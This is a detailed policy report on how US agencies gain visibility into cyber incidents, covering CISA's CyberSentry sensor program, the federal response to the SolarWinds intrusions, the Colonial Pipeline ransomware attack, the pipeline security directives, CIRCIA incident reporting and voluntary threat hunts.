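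CISA's director must use sensitive or classified intelligence to advise companies and help them fix weaknesses in the IT that supports their control systems. CISA must also turn its findings into anonymized reports for other companies, as it did with the cameras. CISA itself still knows which partner the data came from, which is how it could notify the partners exposed to SolarWinds.

**The privacy review (clauses c and d).** CISA's privacy officer had 180 days, until June 25, 2022, to review the program against all applicable privacy laws and report to the House and Senate homeland security committees. The report had to certify compliance or identify violations. The official text, which appears after the *National Cyber Exercise Program* in the U.S. Code, refers to laws on the interception and disclosure of "communities", presumably a mistake for "communications". CISA's director also had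 to give the committees a briefing and a written report on the program by the end of 2022.

The statute did not require either report to be public, and neither seems to be, so outsiders cannot tell whether the privacy officer certified the program or found violations. For EINSTEIN, by contrast, anyone can read the government's legal opinions and privacy assessments.

**Customer data (clause e).** The statute does not let the government obtain information that section 2702 of title 18 forbids a provider to disclose. Section 2702 covers companies that offer the public electronic communication services, such as email, or remote computing services, such as file storage. It generally forbids them to disclose the contents of customers' communications to anyone, or customer records to the government. Exceptions include the customer's consent, some emergencies and disclosures needed to protect the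 provider's own rights or property.

The clause applies even if the provider is willing. A cloud storage company could agree to a CyberSentry sensor and still have no right to give its customers' files to CISA. It might be able to disclose records of an attack on its own systems under the exception for protecting its property, but that exception probably wouldn't cover continuous copying of everybody's traffic. The company and CISA would have to keep customer data away from the sensor or rely on another legal authority.

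Clause (e) probably makes little difference for the program's usual partners. A water utility holds customers' names and payment details, but it does not normally store their files or carry their messages, so section 2702 does not cover it, though other privacy laws might.

Under clause (g), the authority ends on December 27, 2028, unless Congress extends it. CISA ran the pilot before it had this statute, so it might try to continue some monitoring by agreement under its general powers. Companies could be more reluctant to take part, though, if Congress had let the specific authorization lapse.

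### Who reads the data

Livermore did part of the analysis under an agreement with CISA that expired on July 20, 2025, while DHS was still processing the renewal. National laboratories cannot legally work without funding from a government agency. Gleason told the House Committee on Homeland Security on July 22 that the laboratory's threat hunters had stopped monitoring. The sensors were still gathering data, but Livermore's analysts were not allowed to look at it.

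Representative Eric Swalwell, whose district includes the laboratory, asked whether an attack could be under way that the analysts were legally unable to see. Gleason agreed it could. The exchange made the program sound less able to detect attacks than it was. CISA employees and federal contractors were still reviewing the data, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said the program remained "fully operational" and the review of Livermore's agreement had not affected its daily work. CyberScoop's *Contract lapse leaves critical infrastructure cybersecurity sensor data unanalyzed at national lab* includes a fuller statement, in which Butera added that CISA used what it saw in partners' networks to warn other companies.

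Both accounts can be true, because the teams look for somewhat different things. According to Broadband Breakfast's *National Laboratory Ceases Monitoring of U.S. Critical Infrastructure for Cyberthreats*, CISA's monitoring concentrates on known threats, though it can catch some new ones. Livermore specializes in attacks nobody has seen before. During the lapse, CISA could still have spotted a known server or piece of malware, but it would have been more likely to miss something like the cameras, at least until another team developed a similar method. Gleason had an interest in the laboratory's funding, and CISA had an interest in playing down the gap, so neither is an ideal judge of how much the lapse mattered.

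Contractors and staff of an Energy Department laboratory, as well as CISA, may study the traffic of a company that admits a CyberSentry sensor. The laboratory combines that traffic with information from intelligence agencies, although Gleason did not testify that those agencies receive the raw data. When a government team stops participating, the company can still use its own dashboard, but it probably won't have the classified intelligence or the laboratory's methods.

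It is unclear whether the agencies ever renewed Livermore's agreement.

### Size, budget and current status

CISA does not appear to publish the number of partners or their names. Gleason put the number at "a few dozen" in 2025, in sectors that included energy, water, transportation, chemicals, nuclear power, food, dams and manufacturing. That is a tiny share of American infrastructure. At the same hearing, Robert Lee offered a rough guess that about 10 percent of the country's infrastructure had any monitoring of its OT. Lee heads Dragos, an OT security company that sells such monitoring.

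Budget figures are patchy. The Biden administration requested $48.2 million for CyberSentry in fiscal 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Pursuing Partnership, Launches Webpage for CyberSentry Program*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the fiscal 2027 request would cut the program by 75 percent. If spending before the cut was still close to the 2024 request, about $12 million would remain. CISA called CyberSentry "a key capability" and said that better technology would let it spend less.

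That explanation is hard to assess from outside. Tatyana Bolton, who leads an OT security industry coalition, had told the 2025 hearing that CISA needed to modernize its sensors, and named CyberSentry and EINSTEIN among the systems to update. New equipment might be cheaper to run, but it costs money to buy. Analysts are a separate expense, and sensors are not much use if nobody has time to read their data. The same budget would cut the Cyber Analytics and Data System, which combines threat data from across CISA, by 55 percent, so it is less likely that EINSTEIN's missing money moved there.

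CyberSentry probably still operates. The fiscal 2027 budget request would shrink it without ending it, and no announcement of a closure has appeared since. In 2026, CISA ended six other free services for infrastructure companies, all of them assessments that relied on interviews and questionnaires. James Harrell, who oversees the agency's field staff, told staff on August 25 to stop performing the assessments, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

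The evidence that CyberSentry is still running is mostly indirect, though. *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security* (Gottumukkala, 2026), the January testimony in which CISA's acting director set out the agency's priorities, doesn't mention it. The omission is weak evidence by itself, because such testimony leaves out many programs that are still running. A more concrete concern is that CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce since early 2025, so it may have fewer people to examine what the sensors collect, even if all of them are still working.

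## SolarWinds: what federal responders saw in 2020 and 2021

In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service used a tampered software update to break into US agencies and companies. SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor and manage the devices on a network. The intruders got into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion and added a back door, which customers installed as part of a routine update. Nearly 18,000 organizations received the update. Government sensors had not detected the campaign when FireEye, a private security company, discovered it in December while investigating a break-in at its own network.

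The government knew much less about SolarWinds and the other private victims than about civilian agencies, because it could order the agencies to collect evidence and report what they found but could only ask the private victims to do so.

### How the intrusion worked

SolarWinds' chief executive said the intruders had been in the company's network since as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review of the federal response. On a customer's network, the back door looked up a subdomain of a domain the intruders controlled. The reply could direct it to a second server, which the intruders used to send it instructions.

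They did this with only a small share of the 18,000. Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting director, distinguished between "exposed" organizations, which received the update, and "compromised" ones, which the intruders entered. In *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*, Wales (2021) told the Senate that CISA had confirmed nine compromised federal agencies by March 2021.

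The main target seems to have been email in Microsoft's cloud. Many organizations run their own login server, which confirms an employee's identity by signing a digital token, and Microsoft's cloud accepts any token with a valid signature. An intruder who steals the signing key can make a token for any employee without knowing a password. The login looks normal in Microsoft's logs, but the organization's server has no record of issuing the token, so an investigator may need to compare both sets of logs to find a forgery.

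Responders could not find every victim by searching for Orion. The intruders had compromised some Microsoft accounts before the tampered update went out, and in March 2021 CISA still did not know how. CISA said in its main alert on the campaign, *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, that it was investigating token abuse at organizations where nobody had found an affected copy of Orion.

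### Why EINSTEIN missed it

Senator Ron Wyden asked CISA why EINSTEIN had not detected the back door contacting its operators. In a June 2021 letter, CISA (2021) answered that during the intrusions, defenders knew of no address or traffic pattern that would have identified them, so EINSTEIN had no signature to match.

The letter also says EINSTEIN examines traffic that enters a network from outside. This explanation is less convincing, because the sensors also covered outgoing traffic. Once investigators had identified some of the attackers' infrastructure, CISA used EINSTEIN 1's flow records to find agencies that might have been compromised. The sensors had evidently recorded some of the contacts before CISA knew which ones mattered.

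CISA also had a machine learning tool at two internet providers that looked for suspicious traffic without relying on signatures. It missed the campaign too, and CISA said commercial tools of this kind had done no better. In the letter, CISA also acknowledged that, because of encryption, EINSTEIN 2 no longer gave it the visibility it needed.

Wales defended EINSTEIN at a Senate hearing in March 2021, saying it had stopped the threats it was built to stop. He added that FireEye had not found the campaign with an intrusion detection system "and they could not" (Route Fifty, *Senators ask if Einstein, CDM can combat advanced attacks*, 2021). FireEye's inquiry reportedly began when its staff noticed a second phone registered to an employee's account, which a sensor on a network link would be unlikely to reveal.

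CISA agreed with Wyden that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections to the internet would have neutralized the malware, and had seen this happen on some networks. It cautioned that some agencies could not operate that way and that the measure would not work against every kind of intrusion. Wyden also asked what share of agencies had segmented their internal networks, which slows an intruder down. CISA had no data on this, though it had long recommended segmentation.

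### Two earlier sightings

At least two organizations had noticed the back door months earlier without realizing what it was. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2023 that the Justice Department spotted unusual traffic in late May 2020 from a server running a trial version of Orion. The department called in Microsoft and Mandiant, which was then part of FireEye. The investigators suspected a flaw in Orion and asked SolarWinds for help, but its engineers could not find one. The discussions ended in July with the traffic still unexplained.

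Palo Alto Networks, a security company, saw its own Orion server look up the attackers' domain on September 29, 2020. Six days later the server downloaded a new piece of malware, but security software on the machine stopped it from running. The company isolated the server and told SolarWinds. Palo Alto Networks concluded that the attack had failed and thought it was an isolated incident.

SolarWinds had therefore heard about suspicious Orion servers from two customers before December. CISA may have heard about one of them, because the Justice Department told Wired that it had notified CISA at the time. It is unclear what the notice contained, but if it included the attackers' domain, CISA could in principle have searched other agencies' traffic for it in the summer of 2020. The two sightings seem to conflict with CISA's statement that no defender had known of any indicators during the intrusions,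 because a few defenders had at least one, though they did not know that it mattered to anyone else.

### Federal agencies: orders and reports

On December 13, 2020, CISA issued an emergency directive, *ED 21-01*, to civilian agencies. Agencies with trained staff first had to make forensic images of the memory or operating systems of their Orion servers. They also had to search stored network traffic for new outside domains that only a few of their machines had contacted. Every affected agency then had to disconnect Orion or switch it off. By noon the next day, agencies had to tell CISA whether they had found certain malicious files, and each department's chief information officer had to attest that the servers were offline.

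The agencies did most of this work themselves. CISA received reports and attestations, but the directive did not require anyone to send it the forensic images. Agencies without trained staff could skip the imaging and disconnect right away. A computer loses the contents of its memory when it is switched off, so some evidence may have been lost this way. CISA said agencies should leave a disconnected machine running if they could capture the evidence or were looking for someone who could.

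In January 2021, CISA sorted agencies' networks into three categories:

- Category 1 networks had never used an affected version of Orion.
- Category 2 networks had used one, but forensic work showed that the back door had only made its initial contacts.
- Category 3 networks showed evidence that the intruders had gone further.

Flow records could help CISA decide which agencies to worry about, but agencies had to examine memory, disks, network traffic and cloud accounts to tell the second category from the third. An agency that could neither do forensics nor search for known signs of the intruders had to assume it had been breached and contact CISA about finding a qualified firm. An agency in the second category could start using Orion again after telling CISA how it had ruled out further activity, so CISA relied heavily on what agencies concluded about their own networks.

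CISA officials' testimony shows how much CISA relied on agencies' own reports. Wales and Goldstein (2021), in *Modernizing the Federal Civilian Approach to Cybersecurity*, told a House subcommittee that within 72 hours agencies had taken 100 percent of the devices running affected versions offline. Eight days after that testimony, Wales told the Senate that all the agencies *that reported using* an affected version had done so. The second claim is narrower and easier to support, since CISA would not necessarily have known about a server that an agency had overlooked.

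CISA also sent help, and Wales said every agency that asked had received it without delay. He did not say how many responders worked on site or how many examined logs remotely. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that CISA had lacked enough staff, secure space and backup communication systems to respond effectively (DHS OIG, 2023). In April 2021, CISA told agencies with evidence of deeper intrusions to follow detailed instructions for finding and removing the intruders. The agencies had until July 16 to finish, seven months after the first order.

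The Justice Department's breach shows why disconnecting Orion was only a first step. The department said that intruders had compromised about 3 percent of its Microsoft email accounts (Vanian, 2021, *Justice Department email accounts compromised in SolarWinds cyberattack*). In the four US Attorneys' offices in New York State, however, they reached the accounts of at least 80 percent of employees. The department put the period of access at roughly May 7 to December 27, 2020, ending two weeks after CISA ordered agencies to take Orion offline (Packet Storm, *SolarWinds attackers breached email of US prosecutors, says Department of Justice*).

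The directive also covered systems that companies ran on an agency's behalf, including cloud services, but CISA learned about many of these through the agencies. Each agency had to ask its providers whether they used affected versions. If a commercial provider did, the agency had to report this to CISA and give details of the exposed data.

In a joint statement with CISA and the intelligence director's office on January 5, 2021, the FBI said it was identifying victims and collecting and analyzing evidence to establish who was responsible. The statement does not list the victims that had handed over disk images or logs. The NSA supplied intelligence and technical advice. It also examined SolarWinds' repaired version of Orion and verified that the malicious code was gone, which probably required no access to any victim's network.

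### SolarWinds: the company's own account

The directive did not bind SolarWinds, which hired the private firms CrowdStrike and KPMG to investigate the break-in and said it was cooperating with the FBI and other agencies. In January 2021, CrowdStrike described the program the intruders had used to insert the back door into Orion while SolarWinds' computers were building the software.

The government got several of its basic facts from SolarWinds, including the figure of nearly 18,000 exposed customers. GAO attributed the date of the original break-in to the company's chief executive. Public accounts do not make clear whether FBI agents worked at SolarWinds' offices, or whether the bureau received copies of the affected servers or only the private investigators' findings.

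CISA itself had a limited view. In guidance issued on January 6, more than three weeks into the response, it told agencies that the intruders had "longstanding, covert access" to Orion's build process, but that it could not assess how much of SolarWinds' other code they had reached.

This uncertainty affected what CISA told agencies to do. The NSA's examination had established that the known back door was gone, but the intruders had probably studied Orion's code and might have found other weaknesses in it. CISA allowed agencies to use the repaired version only if they accepted the remaining risk and met conditions that included blocking the Orion servers from the public internet. With better evidence from inside SolarWinds, CISA might have known whether all these precautions were necessary.

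### Private victims: warnings and requests

The other private victims had no duty to follow the directive, but CISA published it partly to help companies check their own networks. It also held calls with thousands of public and private organizations. On December 24 it released a tool for finding possibly compromised accounts and applications in Microsoft's cloud. Companies that ran the tool did not have to share the results with CISA.

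Wales said in March 2021 that CISA was working directly with "a small number" of private organizations that had seen suspected or confirmed activity. The White House had said in February that the campaign had compromised about 100 companies. CISA was probably in direct contact with only a fraction of them, though the FBI may have been working with others. CISA did, however, already hold data from the networks of companies in CyberSentry and could search it.

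Microsoft had a broader view because it ran the cloud service the intruders were after. In December 2020 it said it was notifying more than 40 customers the intruders had singled out. By January, CISA had evidence that the intruders were using compromised applications in Microsoft cloud environments. Its *Supply Chain Compromise* describes activity affecting both public and private organizations. CISA did not say how much of this evidence came from victims, from Microsoft or from its own responders. In the letter to Wyden, it said the indicators it later searched for in EINSTEIN data came from both its incident response work and industry sources.

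GAO found that coordinating with the private sector made the agencies' response more efficient. The finding also suggests how much the government depended on companies that could have declined to help.

### Missing logs and restricted information

GAO reported that responders could collect only limited evidence because agencies differed in how much data they had preserved. If an agency had deleted its login records from the spring, in December nobody could check them for forged tokens. CISA told agencies that kept using Orion to store the relevant logs centrally for at least 180 days. The intruders had access to Justice Department mailboxes for about 234 days, so by the end of that period even a 180-day log would have lost roughly the first 54 days.

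Cloud records were a separate problem. Microsoft held the logs of its own service and, at the time, reserved some of its most detailed mailbox records, including those showing which messages someone had opened, for customers with more expensive licenses. An agency without such a license might know that an intruder had entered an account but not what the intruder had read. Wales and Goldstein told the House subcommittee that cloud security standards varied with contracts and vendors' offerings, and that the government might need a common baseline for logging and retention.

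Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in February 2021 that the company's federal contracts also kept it from telling one agency that it had found the intruders in another. Microsoft had to notify each agency separately and ask it to inform the others. The restriction protects agencies' confidential information, but here it slowed CISA's effort to compare victims. GAO found that sharing among the agencies themselves was often "slow, difficult, and time consuming".

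### The powers and rules that followed

President Biden's executive order of May 2021 tried to fix several of these problems. It acknowledged that contract terms could stop technology providers from sharing threat information with CISA and the FBI, and told officials to propose new terms. It also directed agencies to give CISA more detailed data from the security tools on their own computers. According to HSToday, the inspector general later found that CISA had completed all but one of the tasks reviewed under the order. The unfinished task was a framework for working together on security and incident response in federal cloud services, where the intruders had found much of the email.

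In August 2021, the White House budget office set logging rules for agencies. Agencies had to keep most logs readily available for 12 months and in cheaper storage for another 18, and provide relevant logs to CISA and the FBI on request. The rules ranked agencies in tiers from 0 to 3 and gave them two years to reach the top. GAO found that by August 2023 only three of 23 agencies had done so. Another three were at the basic level, and the remaining 17 were at tier 0, labeled "not effective" in the rules. Agencies told GAO they lacked staff and had technical trouble with logging.

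Congress gave CISA $650 million in March 2021. The agency said the money would speed up its shift toward monitoring inside federal networks. "You can only secure what you can see," Wales told the Senate, CyberScoop reported.

The most important new power for federal networks was already law by then. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 allows CISA to hunt for threats on federal information systems without notifying the agency in advance or getting its permission. The provision is now part of section 3553 of title 44 of the U.S. Code (2024). It was not a response to SolarWinds, because both houses had passed the bill before the discovery on December 13, 2020. It became law on January 1, 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto.

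CISA had previously needed an agency's cooperation to search its network. Under the new law, it can look for intruders the agency has not noticed, or check the agency's claim that its network is clean. In practice, it still needs working accounts, enough analysts and usable logs, which the agency may not have kept. Wales called for "persistent threat hunting" across civilian agencies, meaning continuous searches instead of visits after a breach.

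CISA's authority to search networks without permission covers federal information systems, not private networks, and excludes national security systems and those of the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. A system that a contractor runs for an agency may count as federal, but the contract does not make the contractor's other systems federal. If intruders got into another company's software, as they did with SolarWinds, CISA could search the networks of civilian agencies that use the product without asking them, but it would need the company's permission to search the network where the intrusion began.

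## Colonial Pipeline: a private firm between the victim and the government

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021 it shut down its entire pipeline after criminals encrypted its office computers and demanded a ransom. Colonial hired Mandiant, the private firm that had also worked on the SolarWinds intrusions, and turned down CISA's offer to send responders. CISA therefore learned about the break-in from the FBI, Colonial and, eventually, Mandiant. The FBI still recovered most of the ransom, because it could trace the payment without seeing Colonial's network.

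### Six days in May 2021

The earliest trace of the intruders dates from April 29, when someone used an employee's username and password to log in to Colonial's virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect remotely. Cybersecurity Dive attributed that date to testimony by Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer. The VPN profile was an old one that nobody was supposed to be using, and it required a password but no second proof of identity.

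Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, described what followed at a June 2021 hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, published as *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). The intruders, a criminal group called DarkSide, copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours and then encrypted Colonial's IT systems. An employee found the ransom note just before 5 a.m. on Friday, May 7. By 6:10 a.m. the control room had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline.

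The staff did this as a precaution because they could not tell whether the intruders had reached the operational technology that runs the pumps and valves. Blount said that Colonial probably did not know for days. By the time of the hearing, Mandiant had found no evidence that the intruders had reached it.

Colonial called the FBI's Atlanta office that morning. The FBI brought in its DarkSide specialists from California and said it would include CISA in a second call, held shortly after noon. Colonial also hired Mandiant, lawyers and professional negotiators. That evening Blount decided to negotiate, and on May 8 the negotiators paid 75 bitcoins, worth about $4.4 million. The decryption tool DarkSide supplied in return worked only partly, and Colonial also relied on its backups. It began restarting the pipeline on the evening of May 12, after panic buying had helped empty thousands of gas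 stations.

### What the government received

CISA did not examine Colonial's machines. According to the hearing transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives, Eric Goldstein of CISA said on June 15, more than five weeks after the attack, that Colonial had chosen a private firm over CISA's offer of incident response, as the law allowed. CISA therefore gave no help on site. When asked what Colonial had done to protect itself, Goldstein said he lacked "deep visibility" into the company's security at the time of the break-in.

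It is less clear what the FBI could see. Colonial gave it indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, and details of the ransom demand and Colonial's dealings with DarkSide. The testimony does not mention FBI agents copying disks or searching the network, but the bureau declined to appear at the June 15 hearing, so the committee could not ask whether they had.

On May 11, four days after the attack, CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told a Senate committee that the agency had heard from the FBI "fairly quickly" but was waiting for more technical detail, Utility Dive reported. He wanted to know exactly what had happened at Colonial so that CISA could protect others. According to Breaking Defense (2021), CISA uses the kind of information it was missing to tell other organizations how to detect an attack and limit the damage.

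Blount, by contrast, said Colonial had given the FBI and CISA many indicators during the event, and that he believed CISA had posted the attackers' internet addresses for other companies to use. The two accounts are compatible if CISA had a list of suspicious addresses early on but did not yet know how the intruders got in or what they did next. CISA could search other networks for those addresses, but it would have needed the forensic results to warn companies about forgotten VPN accounts.

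Those results had to pass through other organizations first. Blount said Colonial told Mandiant from the beginning to share information if the FBI or CISA had questions, but an agency that can't see the evidence may not know what to ask. The committee's chairman, Gary Peters, said on June 8 that Mandiant was by then sharing information with CISA. The FBI, which had a criminal investigation to protect, also limited what was released. Blount described CISA as circulating the forensic evidence that the FBI "was comfortable seeing released".

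The government also relied on Colonial when it decided how serious the incident was. It never declared a "significant cyber incident" under PPD-41, the directive that assigns agencies their roles, even though the shutdown had emptied gas stations. Goldstein said the event was plainly significant, but the ransomware was a familiar type and, according to information from Colonial, a trusted private firm was managing the response well. CISA could not independently check how well the firm was managing it.

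### Why Colonial did not call CISA

Wales told the Senate committee that Colonial "did not contact CISA directly", ABC 17 News reported. He answered "No" when Senator Rob Portman asked whether the company would have contacted the agency if the FBI had not brought it in.

Blount disputed this. He said that Colonial already knew CISA would be on the noon call, had many other agencies to notify that day, and would have called CISA itself if the FBI had not. His explanation is plausible for the first day, but it doesn't explain why Colonial kept refusing CISA's help. Representative James Langevin said that he had urged Blount at a House hearing a month after the attack to accept the help, and that Blount had refused. Goldstein confirmed that the offer was still open.

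Wales said the wait for the data was unsurprising so early in an investigation and that CISA had good relationships with Colonial and its security firms, according to CyberScoop. Members of Congress were more critical. Bennie Thompson, who chaired the House Committee on Homeland Security, said Colonial had "repeatedly rejected" CISA's technical help.

The government had also seen little of Colonial's network before the attack. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, had approached Colonial in 2020 about a voluntary review of its network design. Colonial postponed the review, citing the pandemic and a move to new offices, and later agreed to a date in late July 2021. Blount doubted that the review would have found the old VPN profile, because he understood the review to be a questionnaire. Colonial's own penetration tests, in which hired specialists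 try to break in, had missed the profile.

### Recovering the ransom from outside

On June 7, 2021, the Department of Justice announced that it had seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins. The seized coins were worth about $2.3 million by then because bitcoin's price had fallen.

Each bitcoin address works somewhat like a bank account number, and whoever holds its private key can move the coins. A public ledger records every transfer between addresses. Colonial gave the FBI the ransom address on Saturday, May 8, and an agent could follow the coins from there with publicly available software.

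The FBI (2021) set out the trail in its affidavit for the seizure warrant:

- On May 8, the 75 bitcoins reached the ransom address, passed through others and split into two amounts, about 63.75 and 11.25.
- On May 9, 63.7 of the larger amount moved to an address in a wallet that contained at least 23 others.
- On May 27, those coins moved with some others to a final address, for which the FBI held the private key.

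The split is almost exactly 85 to 15. DarkSide supplied ransomware as a service, so the larger share may have gone to whoever carried out the attack and the smaller share to the developers as their fee.

A federal magistrate judge in California authorized the seizure under forfeiture laws, which let the government take the proceeds of hacking and property involved in money laundering. The warrant covered the coins at one bitcoin address and did not allow the FBI to enter Colonial's network. The FBI did not explain in the affidavit how it got the private key. Motherboard noted that the warrant placed the property in Northern California, which suggested that agents might have obtained the key with a warrant served on an organization there.

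Investigators seem to have recovered the stolen files from outside Colonial's network as well. Fortune (2021) cited unnamed people who said that DarkSide had stored the data on intermediary servers before sending it to Russia, and that investigators retrieved it after those servers were disabled. Blount confirmed that the data had come back quickly and referred questions to the FBI. He said Colonial did not yet fully understand what the files contained "because of where it has been held since it was retrieved". If the FBI was holding the files, it had a copy of nearly 100 gigabytes of Colonial's documents, though it may never have examined a Colonial computer.

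Both recoveries relied on what the attackers had moved out of the company. Neither could show how DarkSide got in, which systems it had touched or whether it had left itself a way back in. Investigators had to get that evidence from Colonial's logs and machines, which Mandiant was examining.

### Lawyers and the forensic report

Blount said that Colonial "immediately" contacted lawyers with experience of cyberattacks. This is common after a breach, and the outside law firm often hires the forensic investigators too. The testimony does not establish whether Colonial's lawyers hired Mandiant or the company claimed legal privilege over Mandiant's findings. Protecting privilege is still a likely reason for other companies to be careful about what they give the government.

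A company that suffers a breach can expect lawsuits from customers, employees or investors. A forensic report is valuable to these plaintiffs because it may state plainly that, for example, an old VPN account lacked a basic protection. Two legal doctrines can keep the report from them. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, which can include a technical expert's explanations to a lawyer. The work-product doctrine protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a court can still order the company to produce its logs.

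Two rulings shortly before the Colonial attack made this protection look less reliable. The first concerned a 2019 breach at Capital One, a bank that already had a contract with Mandiant for incident response. After the breach, the bank's outside law firm signed a new agreement for Mandiant to do much the same work at the lawyers' direction. In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing it, and a district judge upheld the order the following month. The courts concluded that Mandiant would have written a very similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

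The other case involved the law firm Clark Hill. Guo Wengui, a Chinese businessman and dissident who had been its client, sued the firm after hackers obtained his confidential information. The firm said it had run two investigations, an ordinary one with one security company and a privileged one that its lawyers had commissioned from another. In January 2021 a federal judge in Washington found little evidence that the ordinary investigation had produced any findings of its own, and ordered the firm to hand over the report from the other one. Clark Hill had also shared that report with its IT staff and the FBI, which counted against its claim of privilege.

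These are trial-court rulings, which do not bind other judges, and some companies have won. A Minnesota court let the retailer Target withhold much of the material produced in investigating its 2013 breach, because Target had actually kept two separate teams. But a cautious lawyer could reasonably conclude from the Clark Hill ruling that a client should not give the government the full report.

Sharing indicators is much safer. A company does not waive privilege when it gives the federal government threat indicators under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Goldstein told the House hearing that this law and an older one on infrastructure information also protect what companies share from public-records requests and regulatory use. Lawyers therefore have a reason to let a company send CISA a list of malicious addresses while holding back the account of what went wrong. Colonial's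 disclosures in the first days fit that pattern, though legal caution may not have been the reason for them.

At the Senate hearing, Jon Ossoff asked Blount to promise that the committee would get the same Mandiant report as Colonial's board. Blount promised to be transparent and to "gladly cooperate", but warned that details of the company's defenses were too sensitive to make public.

### What delay can cost other companies

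CISA responds to such caution by arguing that an intruder rarely attacks only one company. Goldstein (2021) wrote in testimony for the June 15 hearing that DarkSide had been associated with hundreds of intrusions in the preceding months. If CISA joins in the first days of a response, it can extract technical indicators and send them to likely targets before the attackers change their servers. Goldstein encouraged victims to hire private responders as well, and said CISA could add expertise in industrial control systems and information from other agencies and earlier incidents.

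The argument is sound in principle, but it is hard to say how much harm the delay did in this case. Within four days CISA and the FBI had published advice on ransomware, to which they later added indicators from the Colonial intrusion. CISA also held a call for infrastructure companies that drew more than 8,000 participants, and was monitoring its pipeline partners' networks through CyberSentry. Nobody at the hearings identified a company that DarkSide was able to breach because Colonial's data came late. The general advice, such as requiring a second proof of identity for remote logins, did not depend on Colonial's evidence.

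The attacks that CISA never heard about were a larger problem. Goldstein could not tell the House what share of ransomware victims reported to CISA, because reporting was mostly voluntary. Representative Yvette Clarke asked what would happen if a victim hired a private firm, declined CISA's help and never told the government. She was already drafting a bill to require reports.

### The pipeline directives

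TSA acted first, because it already had the power to issue binding security directives to pipeline companies. Its first directive took effect on May 28, 2021, three weeks after the attack. Operators of critical pipelines had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator whom the government could reach at any time, and compare their practices with TSA's guidelines. Each report had to describe the incident, its effect on IT and operational systems, the company's response, and any malicious addresses or software the company had found. TSA extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours in 2022.

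Representative Elissa Slotkin asked how this would work if hackers attacked a pipeline in Michigan. Goldstein replied that the company would have to report the attack, and that CISA would assess the report and probably offer help. The company could still say that it had hired somebody else.

A second directive, in July 2021, required specific protective measures. TSA rewrote it a year later so that operators could propose their own methods in a plan for TSA to approve. The 2022 version also lets TSA inspect or copy records that show whether a company is complying, including network diagrams, firewall rules, log files and a recording of up to 24 hours of network traffic.

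This provision goes well beyond incident reporting because it can give TSA traffic from inside a pipeline company, but it is much narrower than a CyberSentry sensor. The recording covers a day at most and is meant to check the company's defenses. TSA would see an intruder in it only if the intruder were active on the recorded links during that time.

### CIRCIA

Congress extended mandatory reporting beyond pipelines in March 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). A covered company will have to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

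An incident report must include the following, as far as the company knows it:

- which systems the incident affected and what they do;
- when it happened and how it affected operations;
- which vulnerabilities the attackers exploited, what defenses were in place and what methods the attackers used;
- what kinds of information they probably obtained;
- anything that could identify them.

A ransom report must give the amount, the date and the payment instructions, including the address for any cryptocurrency. The FBI used such an address to trace Colonial's payment.

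These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover more than 300,000 organizations. The agency missed its legal deadline of October 2025 to finish the rule and moved its target to May 2026. It is unclear whether the rule is in force as of December 2026.

Even with the rule in force, CISA would receive the victim's own description of the incident. The law lets a company submit its report through an incident response firm or a law firm, so the same private advisers could still decide how to word the findings. The 72-hour deadline also limits what a report can contain. Three days after finding the ransom note, Colonial may still not have known whether the intruders had reached its pipeline controls, and could only have told CISA that it was investigating. CIRCIA requires updates when substantial new information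 emerges, but the company or its responder has to find that information first.

If a company stays silent, CISA can request information, issue a subpoena if it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, and ask the Justice Department to enforce the subpoena in court. Companies must also preserve relevant data for at least two years. Under the proposed rule, this data would include logs, forensic evidence and any forensic reports. The data would stay with the company, however, and CIRCIA does not authorize CISA to install a sensor, log in to a machine or send uninvited responders.

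## A federal threat hunt at an infrastructure operator, and what agencies may do with the data

CISA can send responders into a private company's network only if the company invites them, and some companies do. In July 2025, CISA and the US Coast Guard published an advisory about a threat hunt at an unnamed infrastructure operator. The team found no intruder, but it found administrator passwords in readable files. With the company's permission, it used one of them to log in to a workstation and connect from there to another.

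Responders can therefore see and do things that sensors cannot. The law restricts agencies' use of the results less than a company might expect. The main statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects technical descriptions of threats but not everything a responder finds.

### The request

Section 659 of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires CISA to maintain hunt and incident response teams, which help companies "as appropriate and upon request". Whether to help a company that asks is entirely up to CISA's director. CISA may add private security specialists to a team only with the company's approval.

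The section does give CISA one narrow power to compel information. If CISA finds a vulnerable infrastructure device on the internet and cannot identify its owner, it can subpoena basic subscriber details so that it can warn the owner. Each subpoena can cover at most 20 devices and does not let CISA look inside them.

CISA typically has to document a request and make sure it has the necessary consents. It uses standard templates and will not change the terms for individual companies, according to its *Resources for Lawyers*. CISA does not appear to publish the template for hunts, but it refers lawyers to the terms of its indicator-sharing service as an example of the usual form.

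The American Public Power Association's *IR Check List* tells utilities to expect the FBI's own forms, one consenting to a search of their computers and two for network monitoring. The search form states the scope of the consent, and the checklist suggests that the utility consider restricting it. A company that accepts CISA's fixed terms presumably has to set limits instead by agreeing with the team on which systems to examine.

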